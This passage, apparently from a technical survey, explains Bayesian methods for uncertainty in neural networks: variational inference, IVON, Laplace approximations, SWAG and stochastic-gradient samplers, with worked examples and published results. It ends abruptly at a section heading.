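*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* avoids the shared error by never drawing the weights. A unit's input is a weighted sum of the outputs aᵢ of the layer below. If the weights are independent Gaussians with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, the sum is also Gaussian, with mean Σ aᵢμᵢ and variance Σ aᵢ²σᵢ², so it can be drawn directly and separately for each example. With outputs of 1 and 2, weight means of 0.5 and −0.2, and weight standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, the sum has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.61. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units then needs 1,000 random numbers per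 example instead of a million. Early in the training of a network to read digits, this method reduced the gradient variance in the top layer from 49,000 to 7,800, compared with 2,800 without any weight noise.

The trick is exact only for fully connected layers. A convolutional layer, the main component of image networks, applies the same weights at many positions, so the sums at those positions are not independent.

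Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, found a method that also works there. It draws one matrix of weight perturbations ΔW for the minibatch and then gives each example n its own pattern of signs:

ΔWₙ = ΔW ∘ (rₙ sₙᵀ)

Here ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and rₙ and sₙ are vectors of random +1s and −1s. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so flipping signs does not change its distribution. Two examples have perturbations of the same size, but the signs agree only half the time, so the perturbations are uncorrelated. Flipping the signs of a layer's inputs and outputs has the same effect as flipping the signs of its weights, so the layer needs only two matrix multiplications instead of one.

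As minibatches grew, the measured variance with shared perturbations stopped falling between 100 and 1,000 examples, while with Flipout it kept falling up to the largest size tested, about 8,000. With Flipout, Bayes by Backprop needed about a third as many steps, each requiring roughly twice as much computation, for an overall speedup of 1.5 times.

### When the divergence outweighs the data

Less noise helps the optimizer reach the minimum of the objective, but the network at that minimum may be bad. The objective sums the divergence over weights and the data term over examples, and modern networks have far more weights than examples. A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters has 224 of them for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Giving all ten classes equal probability produces a loss of 2.3 nats per image, or about 115,000 nats over the training set. Learning the labels can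 reduce the data term by at most that amount, which is 0.01 nats per parameter. A weight that keeps the prior's full spread adds that much divergence when its mean moves just 0.14 prior standard deviations from zero.

The objective can therefore favor leaving most weights close to the prior and setting the weights after them to zero to remove the noise they cause. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves a version of this for mean-field networks, showing that the divergence pulls every output-layer weight towards zero as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. It also cites Trippe and Turner's earlier finding that such pruned networks often do worse than simpler ones that don't permit pruning.

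Practitioners get around this by multiplying the divergence by a factor λ below 1. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* already used a λ of one third, which seemed to prevent underfitting. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, list values from a half down to 0.00001 in published work. Dividing the whole objective by λ shows that a λ of 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times.

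Overcounting makes the network more certain than the data warrant. In the one-weight example, λ = 0.1 makes ten examples count as a hundred, and σ falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The fix for underfitting therefore removes some of the disagreement that should reveal unfamiliar inputs. The ranking of inputs might stay the same if all the spreads shrank by the same factor, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

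### Cold posteriors

One might blame the need for λ on the crude mean-field family. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by dispensing with the family altogether. They drew weight settings from the posterior with a simulated random walk and varied a temperature T, which replaces the posterior by

p(w | D)^(1/T), rescaled to add up to one

T = 1 is the ordinary posterior. A lower T sharpens it, and this "cold" posterior counts both the data and the prior 1/T times. (Down-weighting the divergence overcounts only the data.)

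For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaging over the ordinary posterior (T = 1) gave worse predictions than a single conventionally trained network. Temperatures below 0.1 improved both accuracy and likelihood, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat the single network. For a network that classifies film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

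A faulty random walk could have produced the same pattern, so they also tested the walk on artificial data generated from the prior. T = 1 performed best there, as theory predicts, which suggests that the problem on real data lies in the prior or the likelihood. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) suggests that common priors imply noisy labels, whereas people labelled datasets like CIFAR-10 so carefully that a second label for the same image would add almost no information. A lower temperature better reflects this confidence in the labels. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image, also accounts for some of the published factors, because those researchers deliberately counted the copies as extra data.

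If the exact posterior under a standard prior predicts poorly, approximating it more closely may not improve predictions. This weakens the objection that Monte Carlo dropout's distribution is far from the posterior.

### Do independent weights matter?

In 1992 the physicist David MacKay wrote that ignoring correlations between a network's weights was "no good", because the correlations in the posterior are strong. A small example shows why this could be fatal for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights have standard Gaussian priors, and the training data are ten examples at (1, 1) with noise of standard deviation 1. The labels determine the sum of the two weights but carry no information about their difference. At the unfamiliar input (1, −1), the output depends only on the difference. The standard deviation of the output is then:

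| Input | Exact posterior | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), familiar | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| (1, −1), unfamiliar | 1.41 | 0.43 |

The exact posterior gives the unfamiliar input more than four times the uncertainty of the familiar one. The mean-field approximation gives both the same uncertainty, so its AUROC on these two inputs would be 0.5.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, replied that this objection applies mainly to shallow networks. Predictions depend on the function the weights produce together, and in a deep network each coefficient of that function is a sum of products of weights from several layers. Two products that share a factor vary together even if the weights themselves are independent. In the example above, one could add a hidden unit that computes x₁ − x₂ and has an output weight with a wide spread. This unit adds no uncertainty at (1, 1)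 but a lot at (1, −1), so independent weights can now produce the uncertainty that was missing.

Farquhar and colleagues proved several general versions of this. In a network without nonlinear functions, three layers of independent weights can make every pair of coefficients correlated. They extended the result locally to networks with activation functions that are never exactly zero. They expect it to hold for ordinary ReLU units too, but did not prove this. They also proved that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match any reasonably smooth predictive distribution as closely as desired, if its second hidden layer is wide enough.

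The last proof shows that a good setting of the Gaussians exists, but not that training will find it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that such a setting may require very small spreads for some weights, which the divergence penalizes heavily. The hidden unit in the example needs small spreads because it cancels at (1, 1) only if its two input weights are nearly exact. The theorem about infinitely wide networks also shows that adding units can make the optimum worse, even though it makes better settings available.

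Farquhar and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging about what happens in practice. They sampled the posterior of networks with about 1,000 parameters and fitted two Gaussians to the samples around one peak, one with correlations and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the approximation much worse in shallow networks but only slightly worse in deeper ones. They also compared published ImageNet results for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected during training. For a DenseNet-161, accuracy was 78.6% with or without correlations, but the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy) was 0.046 without them and 0.020 with them. They call the difference marginal, which seems an understatement when one error is more than twice the other. None of these comparisons used unfamiliar inputs, where the small example suggests that correlations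 matter most.

### IVON

For most of a decade, learned weight distributions performed worse than ordinary training on large networks. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimizer called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) that matched ordinary training. Like Bayes by Backprop, IVON uses independent Gaussians and minimizes the same kind of objective, but it obtains the spreads from quantities that an optimizer tracks anyway.

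The standard optimizer Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients for each weight and takes smaller steps where the average is large. IVON instead keeps a running average h of the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weight moves. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw weights θ from the current Gaussians, with means m and spreads σ, and compute the gradient ĝ of the average loss at θ.
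2. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ · (θ − m)/σ².
3. Blend ĝ and ĥ into their running averages g and h.
4. Update the means: m ← m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate and δ the weight decay.
5. Set the spreads: σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)), where λ is normally the number of training examples. (This λ multiplies the data term, so raising it has the same effect as down-weighting the divergence.)

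The estimate in step 2 works because, for a quadratic loss with curvature c, the gradient at θ is c(θ − m) plus a constant. Multiplying by (θ − m)/σ² and averaging over draws gives c. Individual estimates can be negative, so IVON adds a small correction that keeps h positive.

Step 5 gives a weight a wider spread where the loss curves less. In the one-weight problem, the curvature h is 1, λ is 10, and the prior corresponds to δ = 0.1. The formula gives σ = 1/√11 = 0.30, which again matches the exact posterior. With 50,000 examples and the same h and δ, σ would be 0.004.

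IVON's predecessor needed the squared gradient of every individual example, which roughly doubled the computation required for training. IVON needs one extra multiplication per weight. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) shows that its code corresponds line by line to Adam's.

Shen and colleagues used their method to train language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch. The largest, with 773 million parameters, reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 12.6, compared with 13.0 using AdamW, a common version of Adam. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with their method reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 75.2% using AdamW and 76.6% using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the stronger baseline for image networks.

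IVON's mean weights alone scored 77.3%, so most of the accuracy gain came without averaging over weights. Averaging 64 sampled networks mainly improved calibration. The calibration error was 0.038 for SGD, 0.035 for IVON's mean weights and 0.022 for the 64-network average.

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using a small ResNet. Bayes by Backprop had an accuracy of 91.1%, below the 91.9% of both SGD and Monte Carlo dropout. IVON reached 92.7%, and a deep ensemble of five networks reached 93.6%. IVON and Monte Carlo dropout had the same calibration error, 0.008, but IVON was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. They also report that IVON works poorly with batch normalization, a component of many image networks.

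### Later experience with IVON

Other groups have since adopted IVON for tasks that need uncertainty estimates. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) uses it to train models that answer questions about images and can decline to answer, and reports that IVON was effective. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) builds on IVON to create a training method that protects the privacy of individual examples.

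Its settings still need care. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) recommends stabilizing training with a small initial h and a large λ. Shen and colleagues had warned that too small an initial h can destabilize training, so the large λ has to compensate by shrinking the spreads. Setting λ above the number of examples overcounts the data, which produces a cold posterior.

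IVON's worst result comes from *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method. The paper trained an 83-weight network on 200 examples, starting IVON from 20 random seeds. Even after an exhaustive search for good settings, 14 of the 20 runs diverged. IVON's best run fitted the training data better than the rival did, so its weakness was reliability. A tiny network trained without minibatches is far from the conditions IVON was designed for, but the failures show that its stability on large networks doesn't carry over to every setting.

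Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, compared how epistemic uncertainty changes with network size in ResNets with 11.7 million to 60.2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They expected mutual information to grow with size because a larger network has more ways to fit the same images. It grew with IVON but not with Monte Carlo dropout, and they attribute the lack of growth to limitations of dropout as an inference method. They call the experiment preliminary, and the two sets of networks also differed in optimizer and length of training. The experiment measured average uncertainty on a fixed test set, so it doesn't show whether IVON's additional uncertainty falls on unfamiliar inputs or on all inputs alike.

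## Fitting a Gaussian around a trained network

Bayes by Backprop and IVON each need a training run of their own. The Laplace approximation works on a network that someone has already trained. It centres a Gaussian on the final weights and sets the spread from the curvature of the loss around them. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, trace the idea to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the 1770s and its use in neural networks to David MacKay. They also released a software library that applies it to an existing PyTorch network in a few lines of code. (*laplax* (2025) offers a similar library for JAX, another framework.)

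### From curvature to a Gaussian

Write L(w) for the loss that training minimizes, summed over the examples and including weight decay:

L(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)). Training ends at weights w* where L has a minimum. The slope there is zero, so a second-order expansion has no linear term:

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at w*. Putting this expansion into exp(−L(w)) gives a Gaussian:

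p(w | D) ≈ Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹

With a zero-centred Gaussian prior of variance γ², H is the curvature of the data term plus 1/γ² on the diagonal. The fitted Gaussian is narrower in directions where the loss rises more steeply.

In the one-weight network, L is a parabola, so this Gaussian is the exact posterior. A real network's loss has a more complicated shape, so the Gaussian approximates the posterior only near one minimum.

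### A curvature that is never negative

Training often leaves a large network at a point that isn't a true minimum of the loss. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) measured the curvature of the training loss for a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The largest curvature was 3,580 and the smallest was −272. A Gaussian can't have a negative variance, so the true Hessian can't be used to fit one at such a point.

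The standard substitute is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix. For each example, the second derivative of the loss has two parts. One depends only on the slopes of the network's outputs, and the other multiplies the network's own second derivatives by its prediction error. Gauss–Newton keeps the first part:

G = Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ)

J(x) holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every weight, and Λ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. With two classes and a single logit, Λ is p(1 − p). G is never negative in any direction, and adding the prior makes it strictly positive.

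The discarded part would be zero if the network predicted every training label perfectly, or if its outputs were linear in its weights. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, dismiss perfect prediction as unrealistic and a sign of overfitting. The remaining condition, linearity, matters for how one makes predictions.

For the usual classification losses, G equals the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of gradients over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The empirical Fisher, a variant that takes less compute, uses the actual training labels. The two differ greatly for a confident network. If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, that example adds 0.0099 to the Fisher curvature along the logit but only 0.0001 to the empirical Fisher. Less curvature means a wider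 Gaussian. This may be why Daxberger and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher detected unfamiliar images better, while Gauss–Newton tended to do better on familiar ones.

### Storing the curvature

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Its curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of them, which takes about 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Two smaller forms are common:

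| Form | Entries for this layer | Correlations it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 10¹² | All |
| Diagonal | 10⁶ | None |
| Two Kronecker factors | 2 × 10⁶ | Within the layer, in simplified form |

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, proposed the Kronecker form for this purpose. It relies on a property of backpropagation: for a single example, the gradient for the weight from input i to output k is the product aᵢgₖ, where aᵢ is the layer's input and gₖ is the gradient at its output. The curvature entry for two weights, one from i to k and the other from j to l, is therefore an average of aᵢaⱼgₖgₗ. If one treats the inputs and the gradients as independent, the average splits in two:

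average of aᵢaⱼgₖgₗ ≈ (average of aᵢaⱼ) × (average of gₖgₗ)

The two averages on the right are entries of two separate 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. Inverting these two matrices gives the inverse of the full matrix without having to write the full matrix out. The method treats weights in different layers as independent.

The diagonal form has the same weakness as the mean-field approximation. In the two-weight example, it gives the familiar input (1, 1) and the unfamiliar input (1, −1) the same uncertainty. The Kronecker form recovers the correct standard deviations of 0.31 and 1.41, because both weights belong to one layer. Ritter and colleagues reported that the Kronecker form gave better uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data than either the diagonal form or dropout, and Daxberger and colleagues advise against the diagonal form.

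The prior complicates this, because adding its precision, 1/γ², to the product of two factors doesn't give another such product. Ritter and colleagues add 1/γ to each factor instead. For a single weight with factors 4 and 9 and a prior precision of 1, this gives (4 + 1)(9 + 1) = 50 instead of the correct 4 × 9 + 1 = 37, so the Gaussian is too narrow. Immer and colleagues use an eigendecomposition of the factors to include the prior exactly.

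### Choosing the width of the prior

Weight decay implies a value of γ², but people often tune γ² again after training, which changes the Gaussian but not the trained weights. The value of γ² matters most for unfamiliar inputs, because the prior alone sets the spread in directions that the data don't constrain. In the two-weight example, raising γ² from 1 to 4 doubles the standard deviation at the unfamiliar input, from 1.41 to 2.83, while the standard deviation at the familiar input stays at 0.31.

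This makes validation data a questionable guide for choosing γ². In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) object that the validation likelihood covers only points close to the training data. They chose γ² to give high likelihood on validation images and high entropy on random noise images.

An alternative that needs no extra data is to maximize the evidence, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation provides an estimate of it:

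log p(D) ≈ −L(w*) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

where d is the number of weights. In the one-weight example, with labels that average 2, the evidence is highest at γ² = 3.9. Most other approximations provide no estimate of the evidence, so this is a real advantage of Laplace.

### Predicting with the linearized network

Sampling weights from the Gaussian and averaging the outputs of the sampled networks, as Monte Carlo dropout does with masks, often gives poor predictions, even on familiar inputs.

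A network with two weights in series, u and v, shows why. Its output is u·v·x, the prior on each weight is a standard Gaussian, and the training data are 100 examples at x = 1 with labels averaging 1.01 and noise of standard deviation 1. Training can end at u = v = 1. Other pairs on the curve uv = 1, such as (2, ½), fit about as well. But a Gaussian can only stretch along a straight line, here from (1, 1) towards (2, 0), where the output is zero.

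| Prediction at x = 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with sampled weights | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Linearized network | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A hundred labels determine the output to within about 0.1, so the first row is badly wrong. A detector based on it would raise false alarms on the training data.

The linearized network replaces the outputs with their tangent at the trained weights:

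f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

The linearized network is still a nonlinear function of the input and is linear only in the weights. Immer and colleagues argue that using the Gauss–Newton matrix already amounts to assuming this model, because the matrix omits exactly the terms that vanish when outputs are linear in the weights. The Gaussian is therefore a posterior for the linearized network, and predictions should come from that network too. They illustrated this with a two-parameter classifier, for which they could draw 100,000 samples from the true posterior. The linearized network's predictions closely resembled those from the true posterior, while some weights sampled from the Gaussian gave extremely wrong predictions when used in the original network.

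With linear outputs, the logits have a Gaussian distribution in closed form, with mean f(x, w*) and covariance J(x) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ. One can sample logits from it to compute mutual information, which is cheap because there are only as many dimensions as classes. With two classes, a standard formula called the probit approximation gives the averaged probability directly. If the logit has mean f and variance v, then

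averaged probability ≈ sigmoid( f / √(1 + πv/8) )

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, relate the underfitting to a more general problem. A measure of uncertainty should treat the weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) alike because they define the same function, but most approximate posteriors don't. For the original, non-linearized network, they propose sampling with a diffusion that follows the curved geometry of the weights. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still lists severe underfitting as a known fault of the plain Laplace approximation, and adds that its dependence on how the weights are written can make it unstable.

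*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) also keeps the full network and bends the distribution instead. Starting from the trained weights, the method traces a curve like uv = 1 by repeatedly stepping in the flattest direction and correcting after each step to keep the loss low. It then draws samples scattered around the curve. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, David reports calibration as good as a deep ensemble's with a fifth as much training. However, the method traces only one curve, and in practice it computes the scatter from the steepest directions. A real network has many flat directions, and those are where unfamiliar inputs should produce disagreement.

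Linearization also adds computation, because the straightforward way to compute J(x) takes one backward pass per output. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022) wrote that these computational demands had limited the method to small networks, small datasets and few outputs, and proposed a sampling-based scheme that requires less computation.

Object detectors for cars are a hard case, since they produce many boxes per scene and each box has nine numbers for its position, size, heading and velocity. Fifty boxes would require 450 backward passes. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, replaced them with k + 1 forward passes, however many boxes there are:

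1. Run the trained network once.
2. Draw k weight perturbations from the Laplace Gaussian and shrink each by a small factor ε.
3. Run the network once with each perturbation, and divide the change in its output by ε.
4. Use the spread of these k results as the uncertainty of each box.

The small steps keep the weights where the tangent is accurate. In the two-weight network, a full step from (1, 1) to (2, 0) changes the output by −1. A step one hundredth as long changes it by −0.0001. Dividing by ε gives −0.01, close to the correct slope of zero. The car's boxes also stay as the original detector predicted them, which matters if engineers have already certified that detector. The evaluation compared the uncertainties with the accuracy of the boxes on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, so it tested errors in localization and not the detection of unfamiliar objects.

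### Confidence far from the training data

Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that ReLU networks have a defect. If one multiplies almost any input by a growing factor δ, the probability the network assigns to some class approaches 1. This happens because a ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network as a whole is linear within each of a finite number of regions. As δ grows, the scaled input eventually stays in a single region, where the logits change in proportion to δ.

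Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the weights prevents this. In the probit formula, the mean logit f still grows in proportion to δ, but its standard deviation √v does too, so their ratio levels off. With a Gaussian over just the last layer's weights, the confidence in the limit is at most

sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √(π λ_min / 8) )

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean weights and λ_min is the smallest variance of the Gaussian in any direction. A similar bound holds for a Gaussian over all layers.

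The proof assumes two classes, ReLU or similar activations, and the probit approximation. The Gaussian doesn't have to approximate the posterior well, or at all, but it must have nonzero variance in every direction. Since the formula only divides the logit by a positive number, the predicted class never changes and the network keeps its accuracy, which Monte Carlo dropout doesn't guarantee.

How useful the bound is depends on the spread. Take a classifier whose logit is wx, where w has a mean of 2:

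| Standard deviation of w | Confidence at x = 1 | At x = 10 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.871 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.777 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the guarantee holds, but the classifier is still 99.8% confident arbitrarily far from the data. A wider Gaussian lowers this limit but also lowers confidence near the data. The theorem limits overconfidence but doesn't guarantee detection. In every row, the classifier is more confident on the distant input than on the nearby one, so a detector that flagged low confidence would rank the two in the wrong order.

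The experiments came out better than this worst case, though not everywhere. Kristiadi and colleagues trained two-class networks and tested them on random noise multiplied by 100. For two classes from CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.11, far worse than chance, and a Laplace approximation on the last layer raised it to 0.995. (They had also used random noise, without the multiplication, to tune γ², which makes this a friendly test.)

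The ten-class experiments, which the theorem doesn't cover, used noise multiplied by 2,000. The last-layer version distinguished this noise perfectly from CIFAR-10 images, but its AUROC was only 0.10 when the noise was compared with handwritten digits. The Kronecker version for all layers had AUROCs of 0.88 with CIFAR-10 and 0.97 with the digits.

A camera can't produce such inputs, because pixel values have a maximum. The tree stump on the road is an ordinary image with unusual content, and the bound doesn't apply to it. On real unfamiliar images, the Laplace approximation seems mainly to lower confidence overall. In tests by Daxberger and colleagues with CIFAR-10 networks, it reduced the average confidence on unfamiliar images from 76% to 69%, but raised the AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.922.

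### Adding outliers to the training data

In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, the same three researchers (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2022) asked why Bayesian networks still did worse than the best non-Bayesian detectors. They pointed out that nobody had shown any guarantee for outliers relatively close to the training data. On images of uniform noise, Laplace approximations, variational networks and even deep ensembles made confident predictions. Only Outlier Exposure, a non-Bayesian method, had low confidence.

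Outlier Exposure trains the network on a collection of unfamiliar examples as well as the ordinary ones, and penalizes any departure from equal class probabilities on them. Kristiadi and colleagues suspected that these examples explained the gap, not some flaw in Bayesian inference. To test this, they gave Bayesian networks the same kind of data in four ways:

- an extra class for outliers, with its own weights in the last layer;
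- "soft" labels that are probability vectors, with equal probabilities for outliers;
- soft labels for outliers only, and ordinary labels for everything else;
- ordinary labels throughout, with each outlier appearing once under every class, which reproduces the Outlier Exposure penalty as a likelihood.

Bayesian networks trained this way became competitive with the non-Bayesian detectors, and the simplest option, the extra class, worked best. Outlier Exposure and the Bayesian methods also complemented each other on a two-dimensional toy problem. Outlier Exposure alone gave sensible uncertainty near the training data but was overconfident far from it, and the Bayesian versions were less overconfident there.

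The experiment supports their explanation, but it raises a difficulty for the Bayesian approach, which was originally meant to detect unfamiliar inputs without any examples of them.

### SWAG

SWAG (short for SWA-Gaussian, where SWA is stochastic weight averaging) also fits a Gaussian around a trained network, but it takes the spread from the movement of the weights during further training. Maddox and colleagues proceed as follows:

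1. Start from a trained network and continue stochastic gradient descent at a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep wandering among good solutions.
2. At regular intervals, such as once per pass through the data, add the current weights and their squares to running averages. The average weights become the mean of the Gaussian, θ̄.
3. Subtract the squared mean from the average square, which gives a variance for every weight. These variances form the diagonal matrix Σ_diag.
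4. Store the last K deviations of the weights from their running average as the columns of a matrix D̂. A typical K is 20.

The covariance is half the sum of a diagonal and a low-rank part:

½ · ( Σ_diag + D̂D̂ᵀ / (K − 1) )

The factor of a half is there because both parts include the variance of each weight. To draw a sample, one computes

θ = θ̄ + √½ · Σ_diag^½ z₁ + D̂ z₂ / √(2(K − 1))

where z₁ contains a standard Gaussian random number for every weight and z₂ contains only K of them. A sample is therefore the average network plus a random mixture of the K recorded movements, plus independent noise. The low-rank part captures correlations across the whole network, including between layers, which the Kronecker form ignores.

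Batch normalization layers rescale each unit with a mean and variance measured over the training data. These statistics are correct only for the weights that produced them, so each sampled network with such layers has to process training images again before it can make predictions. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues did this with a tenth of the training set for each of 30 samples. Skipping this step made the predictions significantly worse.

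In theory, the path of an optimizer on a quadratic loss resembles a posterior if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions and the learning rate is right. Maddox and colleagues found that these assumptions fail on real networks. The theoretically ideal learning rate was about 4, while a practical value is 0.1. The width of the Gaussian therefore depends on a learning rate that people choose for other reasons.

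They also compared the Gaussian with the loss. The two agreed very well in the directions in which the weights had moved most. The researchers expected SWAG to underestimate the variance in a random direction, because the weights' path covers only a tiny part of the space.

This could be a serious problem for unfamiliar inputs. In the two-weight example with all training data at (1, 1), every gradient of the data term changes both weights by the same amount. Once training has settled, the difference between the weights stays fixed, although the data don't constrain it. SWAG's standard deviation at the unfamiliar input (1, −1) is then only 0.58 times its value at the familiar one, whereas under the exact posterior the ratio is 4.6. The little uncertainty that remains comes from the diagonal part. Real training data vary much more than this, so the effect should be weaker, but the path still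 can't vary in directions where the gradients are always zero.

Maddox and colleagues tested detection by training a network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and comparing its entropy on those classes with its entropy on the other five. Their measure was a symmetrized KL divergence between the two histograms, where higher means better separated:

| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.31 |
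| Ordinary network | 3.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.04 |
| SWAG, diagonal part only | 2.27 |
| Average weights, no sampling | 1.68 |

Sampling from the full Gaussian gave nearly twice the separation of the average weights alone. But most of that gain recovered what averaging had lost, and the lead over an ordinary network is small. Maddox and colleagues wrote that SWAG and dropout did best on this test, although the ordinary network scored higher than dropout. When Daxberger and colleagues later measured AUROC, SWAG tied with an ordinary network on handwritten digits and scored slightly lower on CIFAR-10 (0.913 against 0.921).

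## Sampling the posterior and training several networks

A Gaussian around one trained network leaves out solutions elsewhere in the space of weights. Posterior samplers are designed to reach them by moving through that space and recording weight settings along the way. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from separate random starts.

### Adding noise to gradient descent

Gradient descent settles at a minimum of the loss. Langevin dynamics, a method from physics, adds Gaussian noise to every step so that the weights keep moving. If the noise is scaled to the step size and the steps are small, the weights spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

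Each step needs the gradient over the whole training set, which is slow. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, used a minibatch instead. Their update, usually abbreviated SGLD, is

Δw = (ε/2) · ( ∇log p(w) + (N/n) · Σᵢ ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) ) + η

Here ε is the step size, the sum runs over the n examples in the minibatch, N/n scales the sum up to the full N examples, and η is Gaussian noise with variance ε. Without η, the update is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with weight decay.

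In the one-weight network with ten examples at x = 1 and labels averaging 2, the gradient is 20 − 11w. From w = 0.5, a step with ε = 0.01 moves the weight 0.07 towards the minimum and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Any single step is mostly noise, but the noise has no consistent direction, so over many steps the gradient moves the weight towards the minimum.

The minibatch adds unwanted noise of its own. Its variance is proportional to ε², while the variance of η is proportional to ε, so smaller steps make the unwanted part negligible. Suppose the ten labels have a standard deviation of 1 and each minibatch contains one example. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.30, and the samples have these:

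| Step size ε | Minibatch noise ÷ added noise (variances) | Spread, full gradient | Spread, one example per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Welling and Teh therefore let ε decay towards zero, slowly enough that the weights can still travel any distance. They tested this on a two-parameter model whose posterior has two peaks. After 10,000 passes over 100 data points, the samples reproduced the true posterior very accurately.

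Small steps also slow exploration of the posterior. Welling and Teh estimated that crossing it takes about one full pass through the data, and conceded that their method is "not a silver bullet". Later users often keep the step size ε fixed. Wang, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, did so because it performed better in their experiments. With a fixed ε, however, the minibatch error never disappears.

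They also pointed out that the samples take up a lot of storage, since each one is a complete copy of the network. They averaged 200 samples, which meant storing 96 million numbers for their larger digit-recognition network, with its 478,410 weights. A ResNet-18 would require 2.2 billion. To avoid this, they trained a second, small network to generate plausible weight settings on demand, after which the stored copies can be deleted.

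### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) explores faster by giving the weights momentum. It treats them as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a landscape whose height is the loss L(w):

1. Give the particle a random momentum.
2. Simulate its motion for many small steps, computing the gradient over all the training data at each one.
3. Compare the total energy (height plus energy of motion) at the start and the end. If it has risen by Δ, accept the end point with probability exp(−Δ), and otherwise return to the start. If it has not risen, always accept.
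4. Record the weights and go back to step 1.

True frictionless motion conserves energy, so any energy change in step 3 is a numerical error, and the accept-or-reject test corrects for it exactly. The chance of acceptance is 61% if the energy rises by 0.5 and 0.7% if it rises by 5. The errors grow with the number of weights, so larger networks need smaller steps.

Minibatches bias this procedure in two ways. Their noisy gradients give the particle random kicks, which add energy on average. And the test in step 3 needs the loss over all the data, so minibatch samplers usually skip it and leave the numerical errors uncorrected. In the SGLD figures for ε = 0.1, uncorrected errors from the large step alone widen the spread from 0.30 to 0.35, and minibatch noise widens it further to 0.66.

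### A near-exact posterior

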